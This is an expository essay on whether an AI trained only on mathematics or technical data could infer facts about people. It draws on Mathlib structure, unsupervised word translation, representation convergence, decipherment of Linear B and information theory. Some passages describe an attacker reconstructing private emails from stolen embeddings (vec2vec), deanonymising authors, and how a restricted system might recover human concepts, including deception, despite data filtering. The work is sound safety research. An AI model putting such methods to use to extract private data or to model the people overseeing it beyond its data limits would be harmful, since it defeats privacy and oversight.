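A reader can learn from a paper about bacterial genomes not only about bacteria but also about the people who wrote it. The paper might report that a certain gene protects a bacterium from a drug, which the gene would do no matter who studied it. But the phrase "these results suggest" shows that the writers can be wrong and expect critics. An opening paragraph about deaths in hospitals shows why they cared, and the acknowledgements show who funded the work.

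### What papers show about their writers

Scientists compete for credit, and this shows in how they publish, even when their findings have nothing to do with people. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it as an anagram, so that he could later prove he had found it first without revealing it to his rivals.

Money and politics affect which problems people work on, even in pure mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups, a proof that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker include Cold War research policy among the influences on that work.

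The order of explanation reflects how people learn. Textbooks put easy cases before hard ones and often give an example before a definition. A reader that could take in a whole book at once would not need this order.

Mathematicians also borrow examples from daily life. The birthday problem asks how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. The answer, 23, comes from arithmetic, but only people who keep track of birthdays would ask the question. In the stable marriage problem, men and women rank one another, and a set of marriages is stable if no man and woman would both rather be married to each other than to their present partners. A system trained only on combinatorics could learn from this that people pair off, prefer some partners to others, and sometimes leave a partner for someone they prefer.

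Most of these traces are harmless, but researchers also write papers to persuade sceptical experts. A large collection of papers therefore contains a lot of evidence about which arguments experts accept and what they fail to check. This evidence is closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant worry about than anything in the satellite data.

People who discuss domain-restricted AI disagree about whether a system trained on mathematics textbooks would learn about the world. Some point out that a person wrote every textbook, and that the examples and analogies describe real things. They accept that a system trained on books without obvious references to the world would probably know less about it, but doubt that it could do much useful work. Others compare mathematics to chess. A program trained only to win at chess wastes resources if it considers anything else, so training tends to remove such considerations.

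How much a system gains from knowing about people depends largely on its training task. A system that learns to predict the next word of a textbook will make fewer errors if it knows about birthdays and marriages. A system that learns to find proofs, which a computer then checks, gets no reward for that knowledge. It might still benefit from knowing that people chose its problems, because people usually pick problems with fairly short solutions.

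### Identifying the authors of anonymous papers

Many journals and conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this conceals authors' identities from a neural network. The researchers selected 2,070 authors, most with dozens of papers each, from more than two million papers on a public preprint server. They removed titles, names and affiliations, and gave the network each paper's text and the surnames of cited authors. The network then named one likely author for each paper it had not seen, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if it matched any of the paper's true authors.

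| What the network received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full text and cited surnames | 73.4% |
| Full text only | 70.0% |
| First 512 words and cited surnames | 60.5% |
| First 512 words only | 49.7% |
| Cited surnames only | 54.3% |
| Cited surnames, without authors' citations of themselves | 43.3% |

Guessing would be right about once in 2,000 attempts. With 5,292 candidates and only 25 papers from each, the network still got 56.4% right.

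These figures reflect more than writing style. Researchers tend to stay with the same topics, so the network could often have recognised the subject instead of the style. The test that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran on contest programs didn't have this problem. For leakage, it hardly matters whether the network recognised topic or style, because a topic can identify a person as well as a turn of phrase can. *ECHO* (2026) concerns the related risk that someone could link anonymous reviews to submitted papers.

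### Removing the human parts of a proof library

Formal mathematics leaves out most of this material. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. Hundreds of people have contributed to Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts 308,129 declarations (named definitions, theorems and similar items) in 7,563 files, and 8.4 million links, each of which records that one declaration uses another.

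Someone could remove the human traces in stages. The table shows these stages for a small invented theorem: if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z + 1.

| What someone has removed | What is left |
|---|---|
| Comments | `theorem le_succ_of_chain (x y z : Nat) (hx : x ≤ y) (hy : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1`, with the proof `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hx hy)` |
| Comments and names | `theorem t9 (v1 v2 v3 : c1) (v4 : c2 v1 v2) (v5 : c2 v2 v3) : c2 v1 (c3 v3 c4)`, with the proof `t7 (t3 v4 v5)` |
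| Everything except the links | t9 uses t3, t7, c1, c2, c3 and c4 |

Mathlib's comments name each file's authors and explain definitions in English. Deleting the comments leaves the declaration names, which are mostly abbreviated English. In `le_succ_of_le`, for example, "le" stands for "less than or equal" and "succ" for "successor". Other names honour people or nations, such as `IsNoetherianRing` for Emmy Noether and `PolishSpace` for Poland.

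Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of mathlib's style is in its names. Aryal trained a simple language model on mathlib's text, without comments, and calculated how many bits per token (a word, part of a name or a symbol) the model needed to encode other text. It needed 5.15 bits for unseen parts of mathlib and 7.00 for proofs by an OpenAI model, and names accounted for 76% of the gap. Human research projects outside mathlib needed 6.67 bits, but the parts of those projects written for later inclusion in mathlib needed only 5.15. Aryal's model had evidently learned the library's house style, which reviewers enforce, rather than a general human style.

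Replacing the names in the proofs removes the English, the surnames and most of the house style, but leaves the logical structure. Aryal reduced each step to its logical form and compared how often each form occurred. The AI's proofs were 5.8 times as far from mathlib as random samples of mathlib were from the rest of the library. About a third of this difference came from automated commands, which fill in routine steps. When Aryal counted each of these commands as a single step, the AI's proofs were still 3.7 times as far away, while the human research projects were about as close as expected by chance. The comparison did not control for subject matter and included only 11 human projects, so it is weak evidence for a distinctively human way of building proofs.

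Renaming hides more of the division into subjects. Li and colleagues grouped the declarations by file, by name and by which ones use each other. They used a rescaled form of mutual information to score the agreement between groupings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical groupings. The two human groupings, by file and by name, scored 0.71 with each other but only 0.34 with the grouping by use. Deleting the names and shuffling the files therefore hides much of how people divide mathematics into fields, because the logic doesn't determine that division.

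Even when reduced to its links, the network still depends on people's choices. About 43.9% of the links exist only because of how someone proved a theorem, so a different proof could remove them. Lean's designers also shaped it, since the software inserts 74.2% of all links automatically. The network is therefore a poor guide to what mathematicians admire. The second most used declaration, with 69,580 uses, is the trivial fact that everything equals itself, and the Chinese remainder theorem, which is famous and more than a thousand years old, isn't in the top hundred.

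A proof library does show that somebody chose what to record. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example of mathematics without selection, in which true statements are joined in pairs with "and", and the results are joined the same way. Starting from ten statements, ten rounds produce about 10¹⁰²⁴, all provable and none worth recording.

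Which mathematics gets formalised depends on human interest and labour. The website *Formalizing 100 Theorems* tracks a list it describes as rather arbitrary, and all 100 theorems now have formal proofs. *TheoremGraph* (2026) covers 24 Lean libraries besides mathlib, mostly research projects on subjects such as sphere packing and prime numbers. Together they supply only 9.5% of the declarations. In a 2024 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one contributor thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, because the proof was so long. A reader with only the network could see which areas were sparse, but not whether they were difficult, unpopular or in need of a volunteer.

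### Human memory or efficient mathematics

Even without names, a library shows how its makers break large ideas into smaller ones. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that human mathematics differs from the mass of provable statements because definitions and lemmas shorten it so well. They compared the length of each mathlib entry as written with its length after replacing every named item by its contents, over and over, until only basic terms remained. If an entry u uses the items v₁, …, vₖ, and uses them w₁, …, wₖ times, its full length is

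L(u) = w₁L(v₁) + … + wₖL(vₖ)

If every entry used the previous one twice, the fully expanded length would double with each layer and reach about 2 × 10⁹⁰ after 300 layers. Mathlib, which has about 300 layers, comes close to this. Its typical expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, and its longest entry expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. As written, however, a typical entry has roughly 50 to 120 tokens, whether it is near the bottom or the top.

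Aksenov and colleagues explain the pattern with two toy languages. In one, order doesn't matter, so an expression is just a number of identical strokes. Naming the powers of ten reduces 999,999 strokes to 54 symbols, nine for each digit. In the other, an expression is a string of letters whose order matters. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so a modest stock of abbreviations cannot help with most of them. If f(s) is the greatest length up to which s symbols are enough for every expression, then, roughly,

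- with powers of ten, f(s) grows like 10^(s/9)
- with strings and a modest stock of abbreviations, f(s) is at most a constant times s.

Mathlib behaves like the first language, although formal proofs look more like the second. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that people work in a small, unusually compressible part of mathematics.

One explanation is that this part of mathematics suits people. Aksenov and colleagues mention our limited capacity to remember definitions and our "inherent laziness", and accept that history and culture also influence what mathematicians find interesting. Barkeshli and colleagues add that a result should have a story that attracts other mathematicians, since mathematics is "part show business". If this explanation is right, a strong reasoner could learn something about human memory and taste from the structure of mathlib.

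The other explanation is that any efficient mathematician would build something similar. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that even an AI a billion times faster than people could not handle a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so it too would have to keep to mathematics where definitions help shorten proofs. Aksenov and colleagues give an example where definitions don't help. A reasoner trying to prove that a typical complicated logical formula has no solution probably has to check an exponential number of cases, whatever definitions it uses.

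Barkeshli and colleagues propose a thought experiment that would help decide between these views. Two groups of mathematicians can ask an all-knowing oracle anything, but the groups cannot talk to each other. Their mathematics could stay similar or diverge. Barkeshli and colleagues expect some of both, as in evolution, where natural laws limit what can happen but accidents determine much of what does.

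AI-written proofs provide a partial test. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof could become if its author named every repeated argument once and reused it, and what share of this saving the author had achieved. Among proofs without automated commands, that share was 86% for mathlib, 82% for the human research projects and 55% for the OpenAI model. So the ability to prove hard theorems doesn't by itself lead a system to reuse arguments as much as people do, and reviewers' polishing of mathlib doesn't explain the difference. But training that rewards correct proofs does little to encourage short ones, so the result doesn't show what an efficient non-human mathematician would do.

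The layers in mathlib probably don't reveal anything specific to humans, because any reasoner with limited memory would need them. The size of each entry is more likely to, since a reasoner that could keep ten thousand definitions in mind might write longer entries and use fewer layers. Even so, a strong reasoner would learn only that the makers had limited memory, and Lean's design and mathlib's house style could explain some of the pattern.

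Some features of proofs that look specifically human also appear in proofs written by AI. For example, an intermediate claim that is used only once doesn't make a proof shorter, so it might seem to be there to help human readers. Such claims make up about 74% of the intermediate claims in mathlib's proofs and 82% of those in the OpenAI model's proofs.

### Proofs written by machines

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification that the Lean contributor had thought too long for people. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days, based on about 15,000 pages of human work. A month earlier, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Anthropic's Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

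No person typed most of such a library, so it contains fewer traces of individuals, but people still determined much of its content. Cureton and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the original human one. It draws on 715 papers and books, and the Axiom team gave the agents a blueprint to start from. People therefore chose the problem, most of the definitions and the general approach, and a reader could still find all three after replacing every name.

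Formalisation removes one kind of trace, the things authors leave unsaid. Mathematicians who write for specialists omit conditions they have already stated and expect readers to notice when two definitions are equivalent. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that FormaTheoria, an AI system from a team led by Tsinghua University, proved four theorems on the way to the classification, working from 1,037 pages of books and papers. It had to state every condition explicitly, and it resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources.

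The gaps and errors that such projects find are also information about people. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof, besides many misprints and missing conditions, and plans to release the full list. Expert authors and readers had missed these mistakes, some of them for decades. A developer who shares Kumar and Garrabrant's worry could train an AI on the Lean code but would have good reason to leave out both the list and the original papers, because an AI could find the mistakes by comparing the papers with the code.

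A library with fewer human traces would have to come from a system that didn't start from human proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues describe one called Minimo, which starts with the rules of a simple logical system, generates conjectures and tries to prove them. Its language model learns only from its own output and is trained to generate conjectures just within its ability to prove. So far, systems of this kind have proved theorems in arithmetic and other elementary subjects. People still chose the axioms and decided that a problem is interesting when it is barely solvable.

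## Recovering meaning from structure alone

A system trained only on Lean code would learn which theorems use the name `PolishSpace` and which other names appear near it, but not that Poland is a country. To test how much meaning such patterns of use can reveal, machine translation researchers have tried to match the words of two languages without a dictionary or any translated sentences.

### Matching two languages without a dictionary

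The usual method starts with embeddings, which a program creates by reading a large amount of text in one language and giving each word a position in a space of, say, 300 dimensions, based on the words that appear around it. "Cat" lands near "dog" because people write similar things about both. If Italians write about the same things, "gatto" should land near "cane" in the Italian space. The two sets of points should have roughly the same shape but different orientations, and a rotation could align them.

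Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found such rotations in three steps:

1. Two programs compete. The first, called the discriminator, guesses whether a given point is an Italian word or a rotated English one. The second adjusts the rotation to make those guesses wrong. Once the discriminator does badly, the clouds roughly overlap.
2. The software collects pairs of common words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages. It treats them as a provisional dictionary and calculates the rotation that fits them best.
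3. To translate a word, the software rotates it and picks the closest word in the other language. Some words, called hubs, are close to a great many others and would come up far too often, so the score subtracts each word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

The second step is a Procrustes problem, like fitting genetic positions to a map of Europe. Let the columns of X be the English positions and those of Y the Italian ones, in matching order. The software has to find the W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖, where W must be orthogonal, meaning that it can rotate or reflect the cloud but not stretch it. Because W leaves lengths unchanged,

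‖WX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀYXᵀ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the best W makes that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition splits YXᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches. Leaving out the stretch gives the answer, W = UVᵀ.

Here is an example with invented positions in two dimensions.

| English word | Position | Italian word | Position | English word after rotation |
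|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | gatto | (0, 2) | (0.33, 1.97) |
| dog | (2, 1) | cane | (−1, 2) | (−0.66, 2.14) |
| bread | (0, 3) | pane | (−3, 1) | (−2.96, 0.49) |
| wine | (−1, 2) | vino | (−2, −1) | (−2.14, −0.66) |

Distances are enough to pair the first three words of each language. The English triangle has sides of 1.0 (cat to dog), 2.8 (dog to bread) and 3.6 (cat to bread), and the Italian one has sides of 1.0, 2.2 and 3.2. Matching the sides in order of length pairs every word correctly. For these pairs, YXᵀ has the rows (−2, −10) and (8, 5), and UVᵀ has the rows (0.16, −0.99) and (0.99, 0.16), which is an anticlockwise rotation of about 81°. The calculation did not use "wine", but the rotation puts it closest to "vino".

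### Near and distant languages

Conneau and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 words per language pair, with 200,000 words to choose from. For English to Spanish, the method did slightly better than a version that started from a dictionary of 5,000 words. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) then tried the method on other languages. They compared it with a version that started from words spelled the same in both languages instead of a dictionary.

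| From English into | Correct without help | Correct with help | Type of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% | Dictionary |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% | Dictionary |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% | Dictionary |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | Identical words |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | Identical words |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% | Identical words |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% | Identical words |
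| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% | Identical words |

More text, even 1.7 billion words, did not help with Finnish. About one run in ten succeeded for Greek, Finnish and Estonian, so the clouds contained usable structure that the adversarial step usually missed. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) report the same kind of failure for many distant language pairs, such as English and Japanese. They attribute this to a first match too poor for the later steps to improve.

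Differences in subject matter reduced accuracy as much as differences in language. Søgaard and colleagues used parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. English and Spanish matched well when both texts were of the same type, but accuracy fell almost to zero when they were not. It also fell to zero when two different algorithms had produced the embeddings. The good results therefore depend on Wikipedia, whose editions describe similar things in similar ways. Matching a corpus of circuit designs with an account of human life would involve a much larger difference in subject matter than matching parliamentary debates with an encyclopedia.

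However, a few known matches can help a lot where structure alone is not enough, as the identical words did for Finnish. Conneau and colleagues mention earlier work by Artetxe and colleagues that started with only the numerals two languages share, and numerals are also common in technical data.

Translation research has since moved to large language models trained on many languages. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) trains a small one, Llama-3.2-1B, to translate between English and Polish using 100,000 Polish sentences and no translations. Several versions of the model jointly translate real sentences, and the results serve as training pairs. Back-translation, in which a system translates a sentence and then learns to recover the original, is still in use, and *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026) applies it to large language models. *Omnilingual MT* (2026)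 extends machine translation to 1,600 languages. *Edeflip* (2025) replaced the adversarial step with a human-made dictionary for English and Yoruba because that step needed too much computing power.

These newer systems are weaker evidence that meaning can be recovered from structure alone. A large language model has usually been trained on some documents that exist in several languages, so it may have learned some word translations from them. The 2017 method is a better test because it kept the two languages separate until it matched them.

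### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If languages have similar shapes because they describe the same world, models trained on pictures might have that shape too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. The name compares the data, such as photographs and sentences, to the shadows that prisoners in Plato's cave see instead of real things.

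Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models agree about which things are similar, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision model found the ten most similar pictures, and a language model that saw only the captions found the ten most similar captions. The score is the average fraction of items that the two lists share. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise, or poor agreement.

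They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some common training methods push a model to make the similarity of two items a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. Suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do, so a model trained on the pictures and a model trained on the descriptions learn the same similarities.

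Language models trained only on text arrange colour words roughly as people perceive colours, and Huh and colleagues got a similar arrangement from which colours occur together in photographs. The photographs are not fully independent evidence about the world, because cameras record colour in three channels chosen to suit human eyes.

Real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. No photograph can express a belief in free speech, for example. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two models' inputs share limits how closely the models can agree. They also expect that special-purpose systems might not converge, because a narrow task may allow shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality. A domain-restricted AI could well be such a system.

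Later tests have weakened the hypothesis. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more pictures. With 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be whatever vehicle is available, so two models can agree for lack of alternatives. With millions, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share only broad categories and arrange the details differently. Stronger language models and richer captions did not change this.

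Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Some measures of similarity rise as models get larger, even for unrelated models. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions many times to see what score chance would give. After the correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall shape disappeared. Larger models were still more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

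The two results are more compatible than they seem. Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 pictures, and Koepke and colleagues point out that among so few, ten neighbours still amount to a broad category. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of local and overall agreement also changed the kind of property they measured, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

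### Translating between models with vec2vec

Text models agree with one another much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings, one for each document. The attacker has neither the documents nor the model that produced the embeddings, but does have a different embedding model. Their method, vec2vec, learns to convert the stolen embeddings into those of the attacker's model without any examples of the same document embedded by both models.

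Like the method for words, vec2vec uses discriminators trained to tell converted embeddings from real ones. It must also meet three conditions. An embedding that goes into the shared space and back out must return unchanged, one that goes to the other model's space and back must end where it started, and the similarities between documents must survive conversion. Jha and colleagues trained it on a million short passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. They checked how often a converted embedding was closest to the right document's embedding. The table covers pairs of models built on different base networks.

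| Test material | Documents to choose from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Patient records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP, a model partly trained on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Another program wrote approximate versions of 50 company emails from their converted embeddings. According to an AI judge, these versions revealed information about up to 80% of the emails, depending on the pair of models. They included names, dates and lunch orders.

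The method is fragile. Training is unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts, and accuracy fell to zero when they removed any one of the main components they tested. Accuracy was 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million, but 81% with 50,000. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations.

Jha and colleagues see their results as strong evidence that text models share a universal structure. But all the models learned from text that people wrote, and the attacker has to know that the stolen documents are text and what language they are in. The shared structure may therefore reflect human writing as much as reality. The attacker can read the emails only because the second model's embeddings come with known words attached. Someone could match two stolen databases from two unknown models without learning what any document was about.

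Matching across different kinds of data is harder. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) pairs images with words by searching for the order that makes the table of distances between images most like the table of distances between words. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders. Koepke and colleagues note that this work used small sets of categories and doubt that such results extend to realistic data. A review, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), reports that unsupervised matching of speech with text works but is less accurate than matching with known pairs.

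### What theory says about translating whales

All these methods match two sets of human data. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues ask whether anyone could translate the communication of sperm whales, which don't talk about the same things as people. They define a correct translation as what a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both languages would say. She might be able to translate some whale remarks only roughly, for example as "something about echolocation".

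The theory assumes a prior instead of a similar body of English text. The prior gives the probability that any given English sentence is a translation from whale, and a large language model could supply it. For example, GPT-3 assigned over 1,000 times more probability to a calf nursing from its mother than from its father. The method tries every translator in some fixed family and keeps the one whose output is most plausible overall.

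Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with sentences about which sea creatures eat which. The English ones are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea". The Welsh ones are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it should mean "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it must mean "shark", which makes "eog" salmon and "bennog" herring.

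In their first model, each language is a network of such facts. The source language has r things to talk about and English has n. Each thing in the English network appears in d facts on average, and α measures how far the two networks agree, from 0 to 1. After m source sentences, with at least 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

(log n)/(α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

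Only the second term shrinks as more sentences arrive. The first remains because some things may have interchangeable places in the network, and no amount of listening would tell them apart. The first term does shrink when d is large, so a complex language is easier to translate than a simple one and needs less common ground.

The second model assumes no grammar at all, only that some statements are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". If α is now the share of possible statements that are nonsense, |T| the number of texts in the source language and |Θ| the number of candidate translators, the error is at most a constant times

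log |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|))

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general.

The theorems depend on strong assumptions. The family of translators must include the correct one, and the prior must not rule out any correct translation. The results also ignore computing time, which could be enormous. The experiments used artificial languages, some with only nine things to talk about, so they don't show that whales have a language of the required kind. Goldwasser and colleagues do show that matching can succeed in principle with partial overlap, provided the translator starts with a good deal of information about what the other side might say.

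### What a system without people could match

A reader with only the three Welsh sentences could work out that one word appears in every sentence and that another can appear twice, but not which word means "shark". Replacing every word with a number would leave the pattern unchanged, so the pattern alone cannot determine the meanings. The reader gets them by matching the pattern to a second structure they already understand, which is why decipherers of lost scripts look for a related known language. In information theory, this second structure is part of the reader's prior knowledge, K.

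A domain-restricted AI would have to find its second structure among the subjects it knows. It could start with physics. A program may contain the line `SECONDS_PER_DAY = 86400`, and astronomical data would show that the sun returns to the same place in the sky after about that many seconds. This links the word "day" to something the system understands. The system could similarly identify the names of chemical elements by their places in formulas. It could then look at names that contain a word it knows, such as `payday`, `birthday` and `holiday`. It would learn that certain days are special, but nothing in physics corresponds to wages or birthdays.

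Models of matter seem to develop a common structure. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Representations in models that read molecules as strings of letters and in models that use the positions of atoms were more similar than those previously compared between language and vision models. Better models of materials also had more similar representations. But when the researchers gave materials models molecules very different from those in training, nearly all the models lost most of the distinctions between these molecules. The researchers conclude that training data still limit these models. The results suggest that physics could help a system interpret the physical parts of human data, but they give little reason to expect today's scientific models to make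 sense of the rest.

Biology would help more, because animals sleep, eat, compete and raise young. A system that knew about them could match "hungry" or "asleep" quite well. It could roughly match "marriage" with the bond between a pair of swans, though it would miss the law and the ceremony. If the data included apes that hide food from rivals, the system could also find a counterpart for deception. A developer who wants to keep a system from modelling humans therefore has more reason to worry about data on animal behaviour than about data on crystals.

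A system could also find the wrong counterpart. In operating systems, a parent is a process that starts another process, called its child. A system that had learned these words from operating systems might apply the same meanings to a school's enrolment software. Much would fit, because each child there also has a parent on record, and the parent existed first. More data would probably expose the mistake, but only if the system had a better candidate meaning to replace it with.

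A system may predict well without matching patterns to the right meanings. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a translator whose output closely fits the prior can predict accurately even if its translations are wrong. Similarly, a system trained on login records could learn that logins often fail twice and then succeed, and that failures are more common after a long absence. It could use this to predict when a password will fail without connecting the pattern to people forgetting their passwords.

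## Lost scripts and messages to other worlds as tests of inference

A system that tried to interpret human data without knowing about people would face much the same problem as a scholar with an undeciphered script. The history of decipherment, and a few experiments with messages for imaginary aliens, therefore give some evidence of how much such a system could infer.

### The decipherment of Linear B

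In 1900, Arthur Evans dug up clay tablets at Knossos, on Crete, written in Linear B, a Bronze Age script that nobody could read. Scholars had no translation of any tablet and did not know the language. They could see that the tablets were lists, because small pictures of men, women, horses and wheels stood next to numerals. Apart from the pictures, the script has about 90 signs. That is too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for every word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable.

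In the 1940s, the American classicist Alice Kober looked for words that began alike and ended differently. She found groups of three, which suggested that the language changed its word endings, as Latin does. Here are two such groups, with the numbers scholars now give the signs:

| | Long form | Other long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 70-52-41-36 | 70-52-41-57 | 70-52-12 |
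| Second word | 26-67-37-36 | 26-67-37-57 | 26-67-05 |

The short form of the first word has sign 12 where the longer forms have 41. Kober proposed that the stem ended in a consonant, which a syllable sign has to combine with the vowel that follows. If so, 41 and 12 start with the same consonant but have different vowels, and so do 37 and 05. Since 41 and 37 come before the same endings, they probably share a vowel, as do 12 and 05. Kober could therefore arrange signs in rows by consonant and columns by vowel without knowing how any of them sounded. She published a table of ten signs in 1948.

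Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended the table to most of the common signs, with the help of newly published tablets from Pylos on the Greek mainland. To get from this grid to sounds, he needed facts from outside the tablets:

1. Sign 08 is very common at the start of words, as a sign for a lone vowel would be. He guessed "a".
2. Signs 06 and 37 resemble the signs for "na" and "ti" in a much later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. Sign 30 was in the same row of the grid as 06 and the same column as 37, so it should be "ni".
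3. Kober's groups occurred at Knossos but not at Pylos, so they might be Cretan place names. One short form, 08-73-30-12, would now read a-?-ni-?. Homer mentions a Cretan harbour called Amnisos, which would make 73 "mi" and 12 "so".
4. The word 70-52-12 then ended in "so". Sign 52 was in the row of "ni" and the column of "so", which made it "no", and the whole word looked like Knossos.

Each new sound value helped fill in others in the same row and column. A word that appeared before totals now read "to-so", close to the Greek *tosos*, "so much". Ventris had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, but on 1 July 1952 he told BBC listeners that the tablets were in Greek.

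The best confirmation came from a tablet that Ventris had not used in the decipherment. In 1953 Carl Blegen, who had excavated Pylos, applied Ventris's sound values to it and read "ti-ri-po-de" beside a picture of three-legged cauldrons. He also found words meaning "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless" next to drawings of jars with four handles, three handles and none.

According to Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, Ventris had values for only about two-thirds of the signs when he made his broadcast, and nearly a sixth are still uncertain or unknown. He could already read about shepherds, potters and three waitresses whose mother was a slave and whose father was a smith. Kober's patterns contain no information about the waitresses. Ventris needed Homer's geography, a Cypriot script and Greek to find them.

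### How much text a solution needs

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a formula for how much coded text a reader needs before only one solution makes sense. He called this amount the unicity distance:

U = H(K)/D

H(K) is the reader's uncertainty about the key, in bits. D is the redundancy of the language, the number of bits by which its regularities reduce the information in each letter. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter. There are 26! possible keys, so H(K) is log₂(26!), about 88 bits. A random letter holds 4.7 bits and a letter of ordinary English about 1.5, so D is about 3.2. Each letter of coded text removes about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the key, so U is 88/3.2, or about 28 letters. After ten letters, about 56 bits remain, and no reader could be sure of the key. Beyond 28 letters there is usually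 only one sensible solution, but the formula doesn't measure how hard it is to find.

The calculation assumes that the reader knows the language. A reader who doesn't know which language it is, but has good statistics for all the candidates, needs only about four more letters, because picking one of 7,000 languages takes 13 bits. If the language is unlike any the reader knows, the reader can't tell a sensible solution from nonsense, so D is effectively zero and no amount of text is enough.

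Loose rules weaken a decipherment in a similar way. Suppose a decipherer allows each sign four readings and picks whichever fits best each time. This adds two bits of freedom per letter, which leaves only 1.2 of the 3.2 bits of redundancy and raises the distance to at least 74 letters. With ten readings per sign, the freedom exceeds the redundancy, and the decipherer can expect to find a plausible solution to a text of any length, even in the wrong language.

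### Scripts that remain unread

Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, shares about 60 signs with it. Scholars can therefore pronounce much of Linear A, but they understand only a few words of the language. One is "ku-ro", which stands before a number that is the sum of the numbers above it, so it must mean something like "total". Many of the surviving texts are inventories, and all of them together contain only about 7,400 signs, compared with more than 50,000 for Linear B.

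*AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (AI Clambake, 2026), written by an acquaintance of the engineer, Tom Di Mino, reports that Di Mino used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to search the Linear A texts and concluded that their language was related to Hebrew. His key step was to read one previously unknown sign as "na", which turned a word in a prayer formula into a Semitic verb for "to dwell". One such match is weak evidence because he was free to choose the sound. Di Mino says his proposed solution also resolves problems in Linear B, which would be a better test. Linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work in June 2026.

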